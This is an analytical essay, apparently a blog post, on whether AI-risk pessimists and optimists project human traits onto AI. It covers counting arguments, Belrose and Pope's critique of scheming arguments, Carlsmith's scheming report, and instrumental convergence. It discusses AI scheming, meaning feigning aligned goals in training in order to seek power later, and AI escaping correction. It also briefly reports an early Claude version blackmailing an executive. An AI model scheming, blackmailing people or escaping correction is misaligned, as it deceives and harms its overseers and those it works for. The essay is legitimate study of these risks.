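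Part of the reason may be that he had changed his mind about his own hopes. He told Hibbard that he had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards", so by 2006 he thought that he too had once been too easily satisfied. His opponents had probably changed as well. In 2001 "somebody" kept insisting that AIs would be selfish, whereas in 2008 people were telling him that a paperclip-maker would keep humans around for the sake of diversity.

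The objection that Yudkowsky accused only optimists of projection is therefore false, though a reader who knew only the 2008 essay could reasonably make it. But he only called fears projection when he didn't share them. Those fears all involved a human feeling, such as resentment, disgust or a thirst for revenge, or a machine too stupid to know what it was doing. In both 2008 and 2025 he feared a capable AI that pursues its own ends and doesn't care about us, and he never called that fear projection.

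## Are the pessimists' own arguments a projection?

Nobody has observed the capable, indifferent AI that Yudkowsky fears, just as nobody has observed the giant insects attracted to women that he uses to illustrate the fallacy. A critic can therefore ask whether the pessimists are also projecting.

### The economist's agent

The projection may have come from economics. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI in blog posts that now make up much of a book. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". He thought the interesting part began when you opened the boxes and changed the designs to produce minds unlike ours.

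Hanson (2008) replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists usually hear the opposite complaint. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, they assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes, have stable and selfish desires, and perfectly enforce every deal. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are ...".

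Hanson was defending his models, and he didn't accuse Yudkowsky of borrowing from them. But the economist's agent looks very much like the paperclip-maker if you replace its selfish desires with a desire for paperclips. Economists got their agent by starting with a person and leaving out whatever made the math difficult. A pessimist who based her idea of AI on that agent would be describing a simplified human as an alien mind.

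However, one argument for the maximiser doesn't start from people. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can take it round this cycle three times, collecting nine pennies and leaving it with the fruit it started with. An agent that notices this has a reason to make its preferences consistent. If its preferences also meet some further conditions of the same kind, it behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity.

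But that quantity can be anything, including how honestly the agent behaves or how well its neighbours are doing. An agent that nobody exploits also has little reason to make its preferences consistent. The argument therefore supports some pressure towards consistency, which is much weaker than single-minded pursuit of one goal, though Yudkowsky doesn't think his case depends on that.

Hanson also drew a much less frightening forecast from the economist's agent. Yudkowsky had written that if human beings were truly selfish, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing. Hanson answered that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest. He thought this disagreement was probably why Yudkowsky feared AI even if no single system raced ahead of the others. A reader objected that Hanson was assuming the legal system of property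 rights would survive in a world of superintelligent machines whose motives nobody knew. The reader had a point, because a deal protects you only while somebody can enforce it. Hanson and Yudkowsky could accept the same selfish agent and still disagree about how powerful it would be.

### An objective inside the machine

Belrose and Pope (2024) explicitly accuse some pessimists of projection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. These pessimists picture an AI as an engine for achieving goals with a separate slot that holds the goal, so that changing the slot's contents would make the same engine pursue something else. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. They say that calling a component an "objective" invites the reader to project a general notion of wanting onto the system. In their view, an AI learns a collection of habits that suit different situations, and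 people later describe these habits as a goal.

Their example is a program that plans operations for a hospital. It prompts a language model for several plans, scores each for the chance of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. One might say that it wants to avoid lawsuits. But they argue that if it searched through a vast number of plans, it would find one that exploited a flaw in the scoring program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

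The example shows that a system can search hard for a high score without becoming cunning. The example is less reassuring about results, since the patients still don't get their operations. It also describes a system that only ranks plans somebody else wrote, whereas the early version of Claude that blackmailed an executive over his affair wrote its own plans.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies would catch just as many if its target were little black dots, so natural selection wouldn't favor either goal over the other. They think there is no hidden fact about which goal the frog has. In their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters in practice. But the frog's two possible goals would lead to different behavior in a pond full of floating black seeds,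 and the pessimists are worried about situations that training never included, such as an AI having enough power to ignore correction.

Pessimists can also reply that they don't expect the first artificial minds to have a clearly separate goal. Nate Soares, whom the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, expects a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" instead. He thinks the danger comes later, when such a mind reflects on itself and resolves its contradictions. This view avoids the accusation that pessimists have imagined a person inside the machine. But someone who admires consistent reasoning might too easily expect other minds to work towards it, and Soares's account needs evidence that they do.

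### Would other people be paperclip-makers?

Hanson came to think that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "them" and want too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith discusses this critique in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He finds parts of the critique implausible, but he thinks the discomfort behind it is real, and he explores that discomfort by applying arguments about AI to human beings.

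Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that losing just one could make the future worthless. People without boredom, for example, might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. The worry is that a nearly right goal matches the right one in ordinary cases but diverges from it in extreme ones. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so any of them will do for that trip, but passengers who stay on longer could end up in Richmond or in Warm Springs, which are far apart.

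Carlsmith then asks why this shouldn't apply to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts as catastrophes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies, arguments and blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If a slightly wrong goal is as bad as making paperclips, then most people's goals are that bad from one another's point of view.

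He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. Someone who agrees with him can explain this in two main ways. Perhaps small differences in values aren't so disastrous, in which case an AI with nearly human values may not be disastrous either. Or perhaps people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls the second idea a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and says it might raise suspicions of wishful thinking.

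A pessimist can reply that we have more reason to trust people than AIs, because people share genes, brains and upbringings that AIs lack. Carlsmith grants the similarities but asks whether they are enough. Yudkowsky seems to think similarity matters a lot. According to Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, Yudkowsky has called human genetic engineering "literally the solution to the alignment problem" and has urged people to work on increasing human intelligence instead of on AI. He could be right, but this is a hopeful forecast about minds nobody has met, and it depends on those minds being like ours.

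The AI that Yudkowsky fears resembles him in one respect. Carlsmith notes that on Yudkowsky's account both humans and AIs aspire to extreme control over the universe, and remarks in passing that Yudkowsky himself "wants to eat the galaxies". Yudkowsky's argument from instrumental convergence would lead him to the same forecast even if his own ambitions were modest, so the resemblance doesn't show that he projected them onto the AI. It is still a reason to check that argument carefully.

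People who warn about AI can be less strict with their own comparisons than with other people's. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that they criticise comparisons of AI with a human, a toaster or Google Maps, and questions whether comparing AI with chimpanzees is much better. Yudkowsky has argued that because our brains are so like chimpanzees' and we are so much more powerful, a small improvement in design must bring a large gain in ability. He added that this comparison alone wouldn't convince him. One reader replied that bottlenose dolphins have brains about the size of ours and haven't taken over the sea. An analogy that suggests danger needs the same independent support as one that suggests safety.

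### Ten friendly goals in a thousand

A different objection concerns what pessimists infer from not knowing an AI's goals. They often argue that an advanced AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny share of these are compatible with our survival, so it will probably have one that isn't. This counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favor any of them.

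Suppose there are 1,000 types of goal, and 10 of them are friendly. If all the types are equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI is 1%. But someone else could say that the AI will either be friendly or not, and that she has no reason to favour one over the other, which makes the chance 50%. A third person might first divide goals by what they are about, and give equal weight to people, other living things, physical objects and the AI itself. If 100 types of goal concern people, including all 10 friendly ones, and she treats those 100 as equally likely, the chance is 2.5%.

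| How someone divides the possibilities | Chance of a friendly goal |
|---|---|
| 1,000 types of goal, 10 of them friendly | 1% |
| Four subjects, one of which is people, with 10 friendly goals among its 100 | 2.5% |
| Friendly or not friendly | 50% |

All three people are describing the same AI, and none of them has said anything about how its developers trained it. To include the training, let w be how many times likelier training is to produce a given friendly type than a given unfriendly one. The chance of a friendly AI is then

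10w / (10w + 990)

If w is 1, the chance of a friendly goal is 1%, the same as the result from counting. If w is 99, the chance is 50%, and if w is 1,000, it is about 91%. Training could also favour unfriendly goals, in which case w is below 1 and the chance is less than 1%. We can't find w by counting goals, because it depends on the training.

A pessimist who goes from "I can't tell which goals training favours" to "training doesn't favour any" commits something very close to form B of the mind projection fallacy. In Jaynes's version, someone doesn't know a cause and concludes that there isn't one. This comparison rests on his definition, since critics of counting arguments don't put their objection in his terms.

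She commits no fallacy if she offers the 1% as a description of her own ignorance. Jaynes thought probabilities should describe what a person knows, and under his principle of maximum entropy, someone who knew only that there were 1,000 types would give each the same probability. She would be mistaken to call the 1% a property of AI, or to keep it after learning something about training.

She still has to justify dividing the possibilities her way, since Jaynes thought that people with the same information should give the same probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. A circle has an equilateral triangle inside it, with the triangle's three corners on the circle. If a straight line is drawn at random from one point on the circle to another, what is the chance that it is longer than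 a side of the triangle?

- If you pick the two ends of the line at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

The post concludes that "random" means nothing until you say how you will choose the line. It also says that people who argue about AI often simplify a complicated mind in different ways, as mapmakers flatten the globe in different ways, and mistake the difference for a disagreement about the mind.

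Jaynes tackled the same puzzle in his 1973 paper "The Well-Posed Problem". He imagined somebody throwing straws at a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's exact position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle moves slightly, and only 1/2 passes this test. He threw some straws and reported that the results agreed. So the right kind of ignorance can sometimes settle a probability. But his reasoning works because the thrower isn't aiming at a particular part of the circle. AI developers are aiming at friendliness, however badly, and nobody has found a similar test that would pick out one way of dividing up an AI's goals.

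In the replies to the 2026 post, a reader argued that friendly goals will have a tiny share under almost any reasonable division, unless you build in very specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and pointed out that most possible DNA strands that would produce something as clever as a mouse would produce a creature without legs, yet evolution had no great trouble giving mice legs. We don't know how hard it is to find a process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

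The reader also asked whether anyone would refuse a bet that paid a billion dollars if advanced AI spared humanity and cost a cent if it didn't. Someone who accepts has some probability in mind, even if she claims deep uncertainty. That is true, but accepting shows only what she believes, not what the AI's goals are. The reader had earlier given rough numbers, which he said were the first to enter his head. He thought the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly was too small to write out. He put the chance at about 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. He concluded that the chance depends almost entirely on the details of training, as the critics had been saying.

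### Networks that ought to have failed

Belrose and Pope's essay responds to a counting argument about scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly planning to gain power. In a report, Carlsmith suggested that a model with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training to pursue that goal later, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

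They answer with a parallel argument that we know is wrong. Researchers taught a network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to get those 992 right and give arbitrary answers to the rest has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways fail on new problems, so by counting we should expect the network to fail, but it learned to add. Larger networks can represent even more wrong answers, yet they usually do better on new problems than smaller ones.

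Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks can be built by deliberately training networks to do badly on new cases. These networks got nearly everything right in training but did little better than chance afterwards. They were often quite similar to the good ones, yet ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing at random from everything that fits the data.

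Steven Byrnes replied that a sensible counting argument wouldn't predict this failure either, because it gives more weight to simple possibilities. A simple rule leaves more of the network free to vary, so more networks follow it, and addition is simple compared with 100 million arbitrary answers. He argued that an AI's goals are different because a clever schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training, so training can reward those answers whatever the AI's reason for giving them. He added that this assumes a model capable of scheming, and that if scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons, the counting argument adds almost nothing.

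One common rule halves a possibility's weight for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. Under this rule, a single goal that takes 5 digits outweighs a thousand goals that take 20 digits each, combined, by about 33 to 1. The number of possible goals then hardly matters, and the argument depends on whether "be good to people" takes few digits or many. Human kindness probably takes many digits to describe from scratch. It may take far fewer for a network that has already learned from a large amount of human writing, because such a network has to represent kindness anyway.

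Another reader in the same discussion described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the AI learned to go right rather than to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. It did not learn a bizarre rule that happened to fit the new examples, though there are vastly more of those. The experiment supports both sides a little. Training produced the wrong goal, as pessimists predict, and a small correction fixed it, but only because the researchers could see what had gone wrong.

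Gyges brings the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, comparing its argument with creationists' claim that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. But evolution modifies existing proteins. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so it is easy to modify one into the other. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. Soares and Yudkowsky claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only if they imagine drawing a mind more or less at random.

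This is partly unfair. The book's online material says that an AI would want something other than what its makers trained it to want because there are many ways to perform well in training. This argument counts only the minds that perform well in training, which makes it much better than one that counts all possible minds. But it doesn't justify the phrase "no matter how it was trained", because someone who doesn't know what training will do can't know that no kind of training will work.

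*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with natural selection and offer no theory that data could refute. It is reasonable to ask them for one. If a pessimist correctly predicted which goals a particular way of training would produce, it wouldn't matter whether she had started from a counting argument.

### The man with the lottery ticket

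Yudkowsky defended this kind of forecast long before Belrose and Pope wrote. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), he tells a story about a news report on a new Australian lottery, in which a man in the street says his odds of winning are "fifty-fifty", because either he wins or he doesn't. The man treats one combination of numbers as if it were as likely as the millions of others combined, so anyone who tells him that he won't win seems to be making a bold prediction without evidence.

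Yudkowsky calls "you won't win", said to a lottery player, an antiprediction, meaning a claim that sounds startling only because focusing on a tiny possibility has made it seem larger to people. He gives "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" as another example. He says he is only declining to bet on the small region of mind design space that contains humour, though the claim sounds like specific knowledge about aliens. By the same reasoning, "the AI won't share our values" would be a modest claim.

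He is right that the 50% in the table is a poor answer. Someone who gets it by treating "friendly" and "not friendly" as equally likely makes the same mistake as the man with the ticket, so it doesn't support optimism. As Yudkowsky presents it, an antiprediction is nearly a maximum-entropy estimate, so Jaynes would have little reason to object to it as a statement of ignorance.

But we are confident about the lottery because we know its organisers built the machine to give every combination the same chance, whereas nobody designed AI training to treat all goals equally. Belrose and Pope make a similar point about coins and dice, which obey the principle of indifference because people design them to. If you applied the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, you would expect many dice to end up balanced on a corner.

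One of Yudkowsky's own antipredictions depends on which scale seems natural to the person making it. He argues that if an AI made of processors that each run two billion steps a second improves itself explosively, it will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19, because the region between them isn't a very wide target. At that speed, the limits are about six days and 160 years. The region looks narrow if you count in powers of ten, as he does. If you count in steps, it contains 99.99% of everything below the upper limit, and "between a week and a century or so" becomes the modest forecast. He admitted that this was a naive version of his argument about timing.

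Aliens might have a sense of humour after all. A reader pointed out that useful traits should turn up often, and that rhyme, which looks like a human quirk, makes a poem easier to remember. Another replied that humour could help only some kinds of mind, and wouldn't help a solitary one at all. Disputes about antipredictions should work like this, with each side giving reasons why a process would or wouldn't produce the trait. Pessimists also reason this way when they argue from instrumental convergence that many different minds will seek power. Gyges notes that they accept this regularity in mind design space but don't look for regularities that might lead to a good outcome.

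### "Not automatically nice"

Even if the optimist admits that she was imagining herself in the AI's place and has no other reason to expect kindness, the pessimist still hasn't shown that the AI is dangerous.

Bryan Caplan made this point in his March 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky. Caplan had challenged people with one favourite disaster to say why it was so much more compelling than all the others. Yudkowsky answered with four claims, which Caplan (2016) printed: the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the possibility that AI could gain ability very quickly or end up far ahead of us, and the conclusion that these together make Unfriendly AI a critical problem.

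In his reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs aren't automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence outright. He rejected rapid gains in ability, at least in spirit, and he rejected the conclusion. "Not automatically nice" seemed to him a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion required something like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and it scared him no more than the nasty governments we already have.

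Caplan was right about the logic. Saying that AIs aren't automatically nice denies only that every AI must be nice, so 99 in 100 could still be nice. Accepting instrumental convergence didn't quite commit him to the view that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, as one of his readers thought. The thesis describes what an agent will do if it has an unfriendly goal and enough power, not how often developers will build one. But Caplan's remark about governments doesn't rule out accidents. Another reader pointed out that every large program ever written has contained bugs, and that repairing them has always involved restarting the machine and restoring a backup.

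Besides the four claims, Yudkowsky compared making a superhuman AI safe to three engineering problems. He said it was like launching a rocket, because methods good enough for bridges fail under the stresses. It was also like sending a probe to Neptune, because testing on Earth doesn't reproduce the journey and a bad enough failure could stop you from repairing the probe. And it was like writing secret codes, because a mistake might leave you with a clever opponent looking for other weaknesses in your precautions. None of these comparisons requires the AI to resemble a person or the pessimist to count goals, so they support his fear better than the size of mind design space does. They do assume that the AI becomes powerful enough to escape correction, which is the claim Caplan rejected.

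So a pessimist has to add that the methods developers use are fairly likely to leave a powerful AI with harmful goals, and that people won't be able to correct it in time. An optimist has to add either that something in those methods ties the AI to human interests and will keep doing so as it becomes more powerful, or that people will still be able to correct it. Neither can establish these claims by showing that the other was projecting.

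Some of the hopeful replies to Caplan's post had this problem too. One reader quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, just as goats are mostly interested in other goats, and to leave us alone as we mostly leave ants alone. Another reader asked how anybody could know what such AIs "will be" interested in. Schmidhuber had attributed a habit of social animals to machines, which is a more thoughtful version of what the magazine illustrator did.

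Yudkowsky wrote as though the burden of proof were on the optimist. He said that if advanced AI didn't ruin the future, he would have to learn some new fact, such as that the problem was much easier than it looked or that safety methods for weaker systems carried over surprisingly well to stronger ones. He allowed that this "wouldn't be extremely surprising". Treating disaster as the default is reasonable if the engineering argument is good, but if the only basis for it is that we have no reason to expect kindness, then we don't know what to expect.

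Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Belrose and Pope find the arguments for scheming seriously lacking and suggest that the chance of it arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They give some positive reasons, for instance that training seems to favour networks whose behaviour doesn't change abruptly with small changes in their input, whereas a schemer must turn against us in response to subtle cues. But these reasons are brief support for such a low estimate. Refuting the case for scheming should return you to whatever probability you would have given it otherwise, which needn't be as low as 0.1%.

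The reader who quoted Schmidhuber gave even odds to each of Yudkowsky's four claims, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that we probably had nothing to worry about. Giving even odds to anything you find debatable is fairly arbitrary, and the claims aren't independent, since the last is meant to follow from the other three. The conclusion is strange even if the figure is right. In the 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world below 1%, and he pointed out that even 1% would be serious.

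Caplan (2017) announced a bet with Yudkowsky. He had paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky would owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had made a similar bet in 2008, for $10 against $1,000, with a reader who later argued that real AIs wouldn't have the kind of goal that pessimists imagine. If Caplan wins, that will be some evidence against Yudkowsky's fears, but it won't show whether AIs were kind, weak or under control.
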